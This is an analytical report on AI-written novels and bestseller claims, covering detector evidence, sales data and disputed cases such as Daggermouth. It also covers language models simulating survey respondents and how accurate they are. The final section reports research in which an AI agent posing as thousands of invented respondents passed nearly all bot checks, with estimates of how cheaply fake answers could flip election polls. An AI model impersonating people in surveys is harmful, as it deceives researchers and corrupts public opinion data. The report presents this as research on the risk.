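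It is unclear whether machine fiction resembles the pleasant novel in this example. Its generic plots and the praise for its easy reading suggest that it might. But readers in the Villanova study found the machine's stories more absorbing on average, and absorption is closer to what keeps people reading. Researchers could learn more by also reporting how many readers gave each text the top mark.

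No blind test of whole novels seems to exist. The longest comparison above used 8,000-word translations, and a human author had supplied the plot. Lawrence says he couldn't have found enough people to read eight novellas, or persuaded busy authors to write them. A leading lab could afford such a test, though. At 250 words a minute, reading two 90,000-word novels takes 12 hours, so 100 readers would need 1,200 hours. Paying them $15 an hour would cost $18,000.

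Such a test could give each reader a machine-written novel and an advance copy of a human-written one in the same genre. The human novels would be ones that publishers expect to sell well but that readers haven't yet read or heard of. Twenty pairs with five readers each would be better than one pair with a hundred. The most useful measures would be whether people finish each book, recommend it and would buy the author's next one. Once the human novels were on sale, the researchers could repeat the analysis with only those that reached the New York Times list.

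## AI-written books on sale, judged against the milestone

As of early October 2026, no novel known to be mainly machine-written appears to have reached the New York Times list. Some people suspect that H. M. Wolfe used AI to write *Daggermouth*, which probably topped the list, but she denies it and nobody has proved it. Sales can't replace a blind test of whole novels, because buyers also respond to covers, prices and publicity. But sales do show whether people will pay for full-length machine-written books, and researchers can now compare thousands of such books with human-written ones.

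### The dispute over *Daggermouth*

*Daggermouth* is a dystopian romance in which a mercenary has to marry the man she failed to assassinate. Wolfe first self-published it as a Kindle e-book, and NHPR's *Check This Out* (2026) gave 28 July 2026 as the release date of a new edition from a traditional publisher. In August the novel ranked first in hardcover fiction on the Publishers Weekly list, which appears in WTOP News' *US-Best-Sellers-Books-PW* (2026). Barnes & Noble advertises it as "An instant #1 New York Times bestseller!" The advertisement is weaker evidence than the list itself and doesn't specify which Times list it means, but the Publishers Weekly ranking makes the claim credible.

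Will Oremus's Atlantic article *Is This What Comes After AI Slop?* made the suspicion widely known. In the title of its translation, the Arabic site Annabaa asks whether the first AI-written novel has entered the bestseller lists. According to the translation (2026), *Daggermouth* had already spent months on USA Today's list, and Simon & Schuster had paid a seven-figure sum in February for the book and its sequel.

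Oremus was writing about *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a study in which Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels. The study names no titles, but Oremus reported that *Daggermouth* was the most popular of the novels with substantial AI text, with a score of 60 percent. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026), a blog post on the dispute, quotes Oremus's concession that "there is no definitive proof that Wolfe used AI". It also reports Wolfe's denial and collects videos by readers who defend her.

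Oremus also quoted Mohit Iyyer, one of the researchers behind Autofiction, who called it "almost statistically impossible" for an entirely human-written book to score 60 percent. That would be right if the detector's mistakes were independent. Pangram divides a text into short windows and labels each one, and Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a false-positive rate of 0.04 percent. If every window in a human-written novel had that chance of being mislabeled, the detector would practically never mislabel more than half of them.

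But mistakes within one book are probably not independent. An author tends to keep the same style throughout, so whatever makes the software misclassify one page may recur on the next. The Week reports that an unnamed detector labelled the thriller writer Andrea Bartz's work 82 percent AI-generated. A score of 60 percent is some evidence of machine writing, but its strength depends on how often Pangram misclassifies whole novels in this genre, which an average over 15 kinds of text doesn't measure.

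The score also means something looser than "60 percent written by AI", because Chakrabarty and colleagues count every window that Pangram labels as anything other than "Human Written". That may include passages that a person wrote and a model polished. They tested self-published editions, and an editor at Simon & Schuster may have changed the text before the hardcover went on sale.

The blog post describes a search for rare expressions as an additional check on whether a machine wrote a book, but the study uses this search to measure how much a book's wording overlaps with earlier books. The search would be a poor test of authorship because its results are too similar for books with and without AI text. Among the 50 top-earning books of each kind, rare expressions made up 45 percent of the words in books with substantial AI text and 38 percent in books with none.

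Only Wolfe and perhaps her publisher know how *Daggermouth* was written, so its bearing on the milestone is uncertain. If her account is correct, the book's success is not evidence about machines. If the detector is correct, a book written jointly by a person and a model, in unknown proportions, reached number one. That would meet the milestone if any amount of human help is allowed, but not if the machine must work unaided.

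### How many new books contain AI text

*Daggermouth* is one title in a market that has grown very quickly. Monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 120,000 in late 2022 to about 300,000 in late 2025, according to *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). It summarises a study by Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, which is also the source of the widely reported claim that about half of the books released on Amazon in 2025 contain AI text.

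Reimers and Waldfogel drew a random sample of 48,193 e-books released between 2020 and 2025 across all 30 of Amazon's categories. They ran about the first 1,000 words of each book through Pangram and counted the book as AI unless the software classified the passage as fully human. The AI share was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30 percent during 2023, 45 percent during 2024 and more than 60 percent during 2025. The Week gives 23 percent for 2023, which may be an average over the year, since the share was still climbing.

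Pangram flagged few books from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so it probably doesn't often mistake human writing for a machine's. The growth in releases is also consistent with its results. If people had kept publishing 120,000 books a month and AI accounted for all the rest, AI books would make up 60 percent of the 300,000 released each month in late 2025, which is close to the share Pangram detected.

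Both checks support the overall trend, but a preview is weak evidence of how much of a particular book a machine wrote. An author might write the opening and have a model write the later chapters, or use a model only to improve the opening. "Half of new books contain AI text" is therefore a safer summary than "machines wrote half of new books".

The figure for novels is lower. Reimers and Waldfogel found that romance had one of the lowest shares of AI writing among the 30 categories, while travel and computing had some of the highest. A guidebook assembled from general knowledge is presumably easier to produce than a romance novel. The Week, however, says that AI writing is most common in popular genres such as romance.

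Chakrabarty and colleagues looked only at genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, published between January 2023 and March 2026, and left out books that had hardly sold. They found no AI text in 62.9 percent of the novels, a small amount in 17.1 percent and a substantial amount, meaning more than a quarter of the windows, in 20.0 percent. The most relevant group for the milestone may be the 15.0 percent of novels in which Pangram flagged more than half of the text.

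### How well these books sell

A large publisher gave Chakrabarty and colleagues daily Amazon sales for each title. The table covers pre-orders and roughly the first three months on sale. The last column is each group's share of sales divided by its share of titles, so 1.00 means the group's books sold as well as the average title.

| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Sales per title (average = 1.00) |
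|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 1.14 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 0.95 |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.61 |
| Over 50% (also in the row above) | 15.0% | 7.9% | 0.53 |

A novel with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as one with none. The gap was a little wider among the top sellers. About 3 percent of the novels with substantial AI text were in the best-selling 5 percent, compared with about 6 percent of the novels without any. This disadvantage is smaller than one might expect, given that critics dismiss such books as worthless.

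The disadvantage may also be shrinking. Novels with substantial AI text rose from almost none of the sales in early 2023 to about 20 percent by the second quarter of 2026. By then they made up 31 percent of the new arrivals in the study's top 25 for each genre. The rankings cover only books in the sample, so a place in the study's top 25 is much easier to get than one in Amazon's.

The best result for a single book is more relevant to the milestone than any average. The top earner among the novels with substantial AI text sold 80,431 copies in its first year, an average of about 1,550 a week, for $643,000. If a large part of those sales came in one week, the novel may have sold as many copies that week as some books on the Times's hardcover lists.

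This is the best evidence so far that a novel with a lot of machine-written text can appeal to readers about as much as the weaker books on the list. It doesn't show that a model could have written the novel unaided, since the study has no information on who planned the plot or how much a person rewrote. Pangram may also have flagged this book by mistake, although such errors are unlikely to explain the pattern across all 2,880 novels with substantial AI text. If the false-positive rate of 0.04 percent applied to whole books, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about five.

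Reimers and Waldfogel found a larger gap for books of all kinds. They had no sales figures for their sample, so they mainly used the number of customer ratings, which rises and falls with sales. Compared with other books from the same category and month, books with AI text would receive about 61 percent fewer ratings over six years. Their average star ratings were lower as well. (The economists have since retitled the paper *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), which describes their measure better, because a widely read book is not necessarily a good one.)

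Most of this gap comes from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. Reimers and Waldfogel followed authors in eight smaller categories who had published more than one book. In 2023, books with AI text received about 89 percent fewer ratings than books without it. Among books by the same author, the difference was only about 35 percent, and it shrank over the next two years. Authors who had been less successful before 2023 were more likely to adopt AI.

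The most popular books, however, showed no detectable gain. Where the number of new releases grew fastest, books outside the top 200 for their category and month had more readers than earlier books at the same rank, but the top 200 did not detectably improve. Up to 2025, the new titles seem to have added many moderately popular books and few, if any, hits. Reimers and Waldfogel take this as a sign that language models may be able to help only so much with the most popular books.

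That conclusion is reasonable for the market but weaker for the milestone, which needs only one success. More than half of a year's releases on Amazon is now over a million books. We estimated earlier that about 1 US title in 13,000 reaches the hardcover fiction list. If books with AI text had only a hundredth of that chance, one would still probably reach the list within a year or two. With so many attempts, a listing is plausible even if the typical machine-written book is poor.

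### Other cases against the four questions

A listing would still need satisfactory answers to the four questions of who wrote the text, how much people helped, what readers knew and which list the book reached. None of the best-known cases has all four.

| Work | Who wrote the text? | How much did people help? | Did readers know? | Did it reach the Times list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Daggermouth* | Disputed; the author denies using AI | Unknown | Suspicions became public around the release of the hardcover | Probably, at number one |
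| Coral Hart's novels | Models, by her own account | She supplies the concept, characters and outline | Not under her current pen names | None known to have |
| *Shy Girl* | Disputed; the author says an acquaintance used AI | Unknown | Some readers suspected it | Not known to have; publisher cancelled the US release |
| *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* | Disputed; the author says he used AI only for research | Unknown | The deal collapsed before publication | No |
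| The 2026 prize story | Disputed | Unknown | Some readers suspected it | Not a book |
| *Death of an Author* | Mostly a computer | A person devised the plot | Yes | Not known to have |

Coral Hart describes how she produces her romances, so there is little doubt about who wrote the text, but her sales are uncertain. She says she has sold more than a million copies of over 370 novels and earned more than $1 million this year. According to iAfrica, nobody has independently verified these figures. In February the New York Times put her sales at about 50,000 copies of more than 200 novels, or roughly 250 copies each. If both totals are right, she sold 950,000 copies in about eight months, around 19 times as many as in the previous year.

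Such a jump is possible, particularly if one or two books sold very well. Her reported income would be about a dollar per copy, which is plausible for cheap e-books. It is unclear whether the total includes free downloads or subscription loans, and a million giveaways would be weak evidence of what people will buy.

Even a million copies would not have to include a bestseller, because the Times ranks titles, not authors. Spread over 370 titles, a million copies would average about 2,700 each over the whole time a book has been on sale. The most relevant claim is that one novel reached Amazon's top 100. A book can enter that ranking briefly on sales from a single shop, so this is a weaker achievement than a week on the Times list. In any case, Hart's novels are joint works.

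*Shy Girl* got further into traditional publishing. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel in February 2025 and that a UK edition followed in November. Hachette cancelled the planned US release in March 2026. A test by Pangram's founder, Max Spero, had suggested that AI generated 78 percent of the text. Ballard says that she did not use AI and that the acquaintance who edited the book did.

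Her account and the test result could both be true. If an editor runs a manuscript through a chatbot and accepts most of its changes, a detector may label much of the text as AI-generated, even though a person invented the story and wrote the original draft. A detector can't distinguish this from a novel that a model drafted from an outline, so the score doesn't show how much human help the book had.

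The offers for Jerry Falade's crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* would be more striking if suspicions that he used AI to write it were true. Fourteen publishers bid for the US rights, and an imprint of Macmillan won with an offer of more than $2 million. The deal collapsed after Falade's agents told the publisher they could no longer support the book because of concerns about AI. Falade says he used AI for research "and not for writing the book itself", and argues that the cancellation was racially motivated.

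The auction is good evidence only that publishers expected this novel to sell. If a model had written most of the manuscript, the auction would also have been close to a blind test of a whole novel, by professionals who backed their judgment with money. But The Week reports no evidence against Falade beyond the agents' loss of confidence, so anyone who cites the auction as proof of what machines can do is assuming that a model wrote most of the book, which is disputed.

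The short-story dispute involving Granta, a British literary magazine, has the same weakness. In *A literary A.I. scandal arrives* (2026), the writer and former literary agent Nathan Bransford says that the prize-winning story has "all the hallmarks of A.I. writing" and that its author is a self-professed AI enthusiast. Neither point proves that AI wrote the story, and Bransford says he fears false accusations more than undisclosed AI. He attributes the prize to Granta but also links to a report that the magazine denies any part in choosing the story. This appears to be the dispute over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whose winning stories Granta publishes.

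Bransford also objects that the story is badly written, which raises the question of why it won. A prize shows that one group of judges liked a story, but not that many people would buy it. The win would therefore be weak evidence for the bestseller milestone even if the author admitted to using a model.

Stephen Marche's *Death of an Author* is a well-documented case. In *The Future of Writing Is a Lot Like Hip Hop*, Marche describes a plan for a book of about 25,000 words, openly written with AI from the start. He has explained his part in it, so nobody needs AI-detection software to work it out. The books that have sold best or attracted the highest bids are not nearly as well documented.

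### Why a success could go unnoticed

A machine-written novel could reach the Times list without anyone being able to show that a machine wrote it. Detection software is the obvious way to check, but its reliability on bestsellers is uncertain. GPTZero's maker claims 99 percent accuracy for its detector, and Pangram's maker claims one false positive in 10,000. In the study by Yucesoy and colleagues, about 313 new titles a year reached the hardcover fiction list. If people wrote all of them, a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag about three a year, while one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag one about every 32 years.

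The difference between those rates determines whether a flagged bestseller is noteworthy or a routine error. Pangram does well in independent tests, but *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced. In the experiment with trained writers, a detector missed nearly all the excerpts by fine-tuned models. Detectors could therefore be least likely to catch the most capable attempt at a bestseller, one by a lab that trained a model for the purpose.

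Amazon requires authors to tell the company about AI-generated text, even if they edited it heavily afterwards, but not about text that AI only helped them write. It doesn't pass this information on to customers. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy quotes a reviewer who blamed Amazon for selling "AI slop without at least informing its customers". Amazon's records of these disclosures would be very useful for judging the milestone, though authors who want to hide their methods may not have answered honestly.

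Authors have commercial reasons to keep quiet about using AI. The Decoder quotes Elizabeth Ann West, co-founder of a company that publishes only AI-generated novels: "If you hide that there's A.I., it sells just fine." It also cites a survey by BookBub, a book-promotion service, in which about a third of more than 1,200 authors used AI for plotting, outlining or writing, and most of those who did had not told their readers. None of the 14,419 novels in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues carried a statement on whether AI was used.

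Copyright gives authors another reason to hide a model's role. The US Copyright Office protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements, and writing prompts alone is not enough. If a publisher announced that a model had written a hit novel unaided, rivals could probably sell their own copies of the text. Publishers therefore have the most reason to hide a novel's origin, or to add human work, when the novel would meet the strictest version of the milestone.

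Large publishers also filter out the books that might provide a test. Most make writers affirm that their work is "original", and they increasingly interpret this as a ban on AI-generated text, although many still accept AI for research or checking grammar. By April 2026, 448 authors and other people in the book trade had signed an open letter asking publishers to pledge never to release books "created by machines". An openly machine-written novel would therefore probably lack a large publisher, which would be a serious handicap regardless of its text.

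The cancellations of *Shy Girl* and Falade's novel are likely to make authors more careful about what they admit. In *Beware the anti-A.I. stampede* (2026), Bransford describes agents who worry about a collapse of trust after the *Shy Girl* decision. An author who has used a model could lose a contract by saying so, so a denial, like a detector's score, can't settle whether the author used one.

For these reasons, the lack of a confirmed machine-written bestseller is only weak evidence that labs couldn't produce one. A clear case is more likely to come from a company like West's Future Fiction Press, which puts an AI disclaimer on each novel's Amazon page. If one of its books reached the Times list, the main remaining question would be how much of the work people had done, which the company could answer by publishing the prompts and drafts.

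## Whether machines can produce the survey answers people give

How well a simulated survey matches a real one depends on which features of the answers a researcher compares. Language models sometimes come close to the average answer, mostly on questions that pollsters have asked for years. They do worse on the spread of opinion and on new questions. They also need a lot of information about a person to predict that person's answers much better than a crude guess would.

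### Averages, spread and individuals

Suppose 100 people answer a question on a five-point scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and 20 of them choose each answer. Their average is 3. A model that answers 3 every time has the same average, but its answers don't show that 40 of the 100 people feel strongly. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 1.4 for the people and zero for the model.

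Matching the average answer is therefore a weak standard. Matching the spread as well is harder, but a model can do both without predicting individuals' answers better than chance. Suppose 100 people split evenly among five answers. A model that produced 20 of each answer and assigned them to people at random would get the totals exactly right, but it would match any given person's answer only a fifth of the time.

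Predicting each person's answer as accurately as possible can make the totals less accurate. Suppose 60 of 100 people with the same background support a policy. The best guess for each person is "support", which is correct 60 times, but the simulated poll then shows unanimous support. A model that picked 60 of them at random as supporters would get the total right but only about 52 of the individual answers. Anyone who claims that a model "matches" people should therefore specify whether it matches their average, their spread or their individual answers.

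### How researchers build a simulated respondent

The cheapest method is to give a model a demographic prompt, a short description such as "a 50-year-old white man from Oregon". Repeating a question with different descriptions gives a simulated sample. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Argyle and colleagues introduced such "silicon samples" in a 2023 paper.

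Early studies suggested that models could reflect the diversity of human views fairly well, but later ones were less favourable. Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) describes a 2024 journal paper by the political scientist James Bisbee and four colleagues. The simulated answers matched the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans but not the range of views within each party. The simulated public was also more polarised than the real one, which Bisbee blames on the partisan internet text in the models' training data.

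A more expensive method is to build a "digital twin", a simulated respondent based on detailed information about one real person, such as an interview transcript or answers to earlier surveys. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes an elaborate version. Pew, a US polling organisation, gave the model each person's demographics, voting history and 71 further items from a 2025 survey of political values. Another model played a social scientist and added observations about what the profile implied. The twin then took the survey one question at a time, in the same order and language as the real person. Each prompt included the twin's earlier answers to help it stay consistent.

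Researchers can also train a model on past surveys so that it can learn how often people give each answer instead of inferring this from general text. This requires many real answers, and the benefit may not extend to questions unlike those in the training data.

### How researchers score the answers

The simplest score is the share of questions on which the model and the person choose the same answer. People don't always answer the same way twice, so some researchers ask them the same questions again after a couple of weeks. If a model agrees with people 68 percent of the time, and people agree with their own earlier answers 80 percent of the time, the model's relative accuracy is 68/80, or 0.85. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the best-known claim that digital twins are "85 percent" accurate refers to this ratio, not raw agreement.

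Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, since nobody should expect a model to predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do. But the ratio makes weak predictions look good. In the study behind the 85 percent claim, predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone would be right 59.3 percent of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5 percent of the time. That method uses no information about individuals, yet its relative accuracy is 0.75. On those questions, a score of 0.85 is only about two-fifths of the way from that baseline to a person's own consistency.

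Scores that give credit for near misses need the same caution. One common measure divides the average distance between the model's answer and the person's by the length of the scale and subtracts the result from 1. In the five-point example, the model that always answers 3 is off by 1.2 points on average. The scale runs from 1 to 5, a length of 4, so the model scores 0.70. Answering at random would score 0.60.

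### Predicting what one person will say

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

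The 85 percent figure comes from an earlier analysis with GPT-4o. The team has since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method chose the person's own answer on 150 survey questions. The last column puts these results on a scale where 0 percent is the accuracy of choosing the most common answer and 100 percent is the person's own consistency.

| Basis for the prediction | Same answer as the person | Relative accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
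|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

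The demographic prompt was hardly better than giving everyone the same answer, even with a leading model from 2026. This is strong evidence against using demographic prompts, the cheapest method, to predict individuals. The detailed twins did much better, and the best prompted version closed two-thirds of the gap.

Part of that success comes from finding answers in the interviews. The team removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the rest. If the model got nearly all of those right, those questions would account for perhaps 2 to 4 points of the interview's 9-point gain over the demographic prompt. Much of the remaining gain presumably came from inference. For example, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

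Decision trees, a standard statistical method, did as well as the best prompted twin. They reached 72.6 percent using demographics and other survey answers, but they had learned from other participants' answers to the same question, and Claude had not seen those answers. Predicting without them would be a real advantage for a pollster with a new question that nobody has answered yet.

The extra information did not improve predictions of behaviour. In the economic games, the average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.29 for twins with interviews and survey answers, 0.27 for demographic prompts and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 on the retest. The simulated players favoured the choices that would earn them the most money more than people did.

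The twins also exaggerated the results of experiments. With the fullest information, the typical simulated effect was about five times as large as the real one, compared with eight times for demographic prompts. The simulations ranked the five experiments' effects in roughly the right order, which could help a researcher choose which experiment to run with people. But a researcher who used the simulated effects to choose a sample size would recruit far too few participants.

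Three members of the team are cofounders of Simile, a company that sells AI simulations of people. The team designed the study and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterward. Outsiders can apply for the survey data and the simulated answers, but not the interviews.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a much less favourable result. They worked with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation, and had their digital twins answer the same questions. The accuracy scores below give credit for near misses.

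| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All of the more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers barely improved accuracy. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether people with higher answers have twins with higher answers, but a correlation of 0.2 means that the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for each question. The earlier interview study calculated it across questions for each person and got much higher values. A model can do well on that version by predicting which statements are popular, even if it can't distinguish one person from another.

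The twins' average answers were not very accurate either. They differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people.

Newer models may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but the relevance of the background information is probably more important. Park's twins were given answers from the same survey they were completing, while Peng's were used to predict opinions on hiring software from personality tests. Park and colleagues similarly warn that an interview about fashion would be little use for predicting answers about exercise. Extra information also did not help their twins in the economic games, even though the twins ran on a 2026 model.

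*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same weakness when models predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires. Most of the models it tested made similar predictions for everyone, so a low average error did not prove that they had learned anything about the individual.

Cost is another limit. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Pew pays its panelists an average of $11 per survey, so the $60 needed to build one detailed twin would pay for about five ordinary surveys of the same person. A twin is therefore worth building only if a researcher can use it many times, on questions close to the original material.

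### Reproducing public opinion

The broadest test of twins on current questions is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Pew reran three surveys it had conducted from January to April 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6 to create twins of its panelists. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated results differed from the human ones by an average of 12 percentage points. On about 28 percent of the questions, the average difference was more than 15 points.

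Similar totals can conceal different answers, as in a question about abortion. Sixty percent of Americans said that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, compared with 62 percent of the twins. But 11 percent of Americans said it should be illegal in all cases, and none of the twins did. Only 13 percent of the twins said it should be legal in all cases, compared with 23 percent of Americans.

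Researchers often measure such mismatches with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of percentages. For the abortion question it is 0.21, so about 21 percent of the twins would have to change their answers to match the public, even though the headline figure is off by only two points.

Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 47 percent of the questions had at least one answer that no twin chose. This never happened with the real panelists. The twins usually avoided the ends of a scale, but sometimes nearly all of them chose one side. For example, 98 percent of the twins said that China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42 percent of Americans.

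The model also had trouble simulating ignorance. Only 52 percent of Americans could identify a right that the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 98 percent of the twins. In Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026), people chose "not sure" on 16 percent of the opinion questions that offered it, while the twins chose it on 4 percent, even though the instructions described not knowing things as realistic. A more capable model won't necessarily do better here, because it can answer even more questions that the typical respondent can't.

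Recent events caused further errors. The twins put approval of President Trump at 46 percent in both January and April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026). The real figures were 37 and 34 percent. Pew's poll of people in October 2025 had found 40 percent, so repeating that number would have been off by 3 and 6 points instead of 9 and 12. For a question that pollsters ask regularly, a simulation is useful only if it is more accurate than the last real poll.

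Other digital twins have done better on the same question. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, report that one system came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. They published the report with Verasight, a polling firm with a commercial interest in human respondents, but the pattern matches Pew's. Familiar questions are the easiest to check, so users may think the system is more reliable on new questions than it is.

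Accuracy also depends on the model. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports average errors of 13.3 points for twins based on GPT-5.1 and 11.4 points for twins based on Claude Opus 4.6 on the same survey. The two models failed on different questions, and without the human results nobody could have known which to trust on which question. On the state of the country, 69 percent of Americans were dissatisfied, as were 70 percent of the Claude twins and all of the GPT twins. But on whether most big problems have clear solutions, GPT was within a point of the public and Claude was 31 points too low.

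Models can probably get closer than twelve points on averages. Pew had each twin answer separately because it wanted to study subgroups and find out where the method fails. It acknowledges that asking a model directly for the percentages in a population is generally more accurate. But that approach produces no individual responses, so a researcher can't later break the results down in new ways.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* reports a model trained specifically to reproduce people's survey answers. On opinion surveys of the kind in its training data, its total variation distance from the real answers was 0.061, about the same as that of Claude Opus 5.5 after seeing a few examples. On new kinds of questions, Claude was closer to the real answers, at 0.033 against the specialised model's 0.047. The specialised model is cheaper to use because it runs on a laptop,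 but its training doesn't seem to have given it an advantage on new kinds of questions.

These distances look very small next to Pew's results, but the baseline distance is also small. On questions held out from surveys that the model had trained on, its distance was 0.045, compared with 0.056 when the national figure was used instead. If using the national figure means assuming that every group answers like the country as a whole, then most of the apparent accuracy comes from groups within a country tending to answer alike. The model places about one more person in a hundred correctly than this baseline does.

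### Differences between groups

A simulation can get a country roughly right and still misrepresent the groups within it, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In Pew's three surveys, the average error was 12.4 points for the whole public, but 13.6 for Democrats and 16.1 for Republicans. It was 12.5 points for white respondents, 13.5 for Asian, 13.9 for Hispanic and 15.1 for Black respondents.

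The twins often made a common view within a group look nearly universal. Fifty-eight percent of Republicans had a favourable view of Israel, compared with 95 percent of their twins. Choosing the most likely answer for each person could produce this error, as with the policy that 60 out of 100 people support. But that method can't explain why 97 percent of Hispanic twins were at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup, when only 43 percent of Hispanic adults were. In that case the model seems to have relied on a stereotype.

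Angelina Wang, an AI researcher at Cornell, found that models simulating members of marginalised groups portray them much as outsiders see them. She compared the result to a film about Black people with only white writers and actors. One plausible cause is that much of the text about a minority comes from people who don't belong to it, and a demographic label in a prompt may not specify whether the model should draw on members' accounts or outsiders'.

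More information about each person seems to narrow the differences in accuracy between groups. In the study by Park and colleagues, the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 points with demographic prompts and 5.2 points with interviews and survey answers. The groups' own consistency on the retest also differed by 5.2 points, so the remaining gap may have little to do with the model. The gaps by race were between 1.8 and 3.6 points, although the gap was larger with the interview alone than with demographic prompts.

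Predicting which group will agree more is easier than predicting by how much. The European model got the direction of group differences right 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a statistical model based on demographics, with a prediction of no difference counted as half right. But a model that puts Republican support for Israel at 95 percent may still have the direction right, so this score doesn't measure exaggeration.

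### An ESPAI question put to 241 models

In November 2026, Kauk gave 241 models from 33 developers a question from the 2023 ESPAI about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings. The table compares the models' answers at their default settings with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question.

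| Measure | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

Kauk asked the models for their own estimates without telling them to answer as AI researchers would, so the experiment only partly tests whether machines can produce the survey answers people give. A well-described panel of simulated researchers might do better. The experiment does show what happens when someone treats different models as different respondents.

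The models' median was twice the researchers' median, and their mean was about two-thirds of the researchers' mean. A more serious problem is that the models' answers varied too little. Some researchers put the risk at zero and others above 70 percent, but someone who had only the models' answers would conclude that the field broadly agrees on about 10 percent.

The models may also have been trained on the ESPAI results, which are public. Of the models' explanations, 18 percent mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. If so, the models still failed to reproduce the results. A model that had learned the typical published estimate would tend to repeat it rather than vary its answers as much as realistic respondents would.

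Newer models' answers varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released later. On this question, at least, progress in AI has made the spread of models' answers less like the spread of people's. Kauk suggests that newer models may share more training data or use similar alignment methods, but the experiment can't separate these causes.

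### Machine answers in online panels

A machine can pass as a human respondent without answering as the public would, because each of its answers only has to be believable for someone. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood published a test of an AI agent that took online surveys using 6,000 invented demographic profiles. Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish* reports that the agent passed 99.8 percent of the checks that survey designers commonly use to catch bots and careless respondents.

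A few machine-written answers could change the result of a close election poll. Thubron, in *This AI mimics humans so perfectly it can corrupt public opinion polls*, gives Westwood's estimate that between 10 and 52 false answers would have reversed the leader in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is 15 people, so 16 extra answers for the other candidate would reverse it. Westwood puts the cost at about five cents per answer, so 52 would cost less than three dollars.

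Money is a more ordinary motive than manipulation, because a human participant typically earns around $1.50 for a survey. How much a cheat can earn depends on the type of panel. Anyone can join an opt-in panel, and Pew Research Center calculates that five automated accounts could earn $30,000 a month if each took 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey. Pew selects its own panelists at random and gives each fewer than two surveys a month, so a cheat could make about $22.

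Westwood showed what AI can do in surveys, but not how often people use it there. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Guntuku, 2026) measured this use by matching participants' donated ChatGPT histories with their records on a research platform. The data covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies. Only 1 percent of the submissions were AI-assisted, and this share did not detectably increase over more than three years. Five percent of the participants accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

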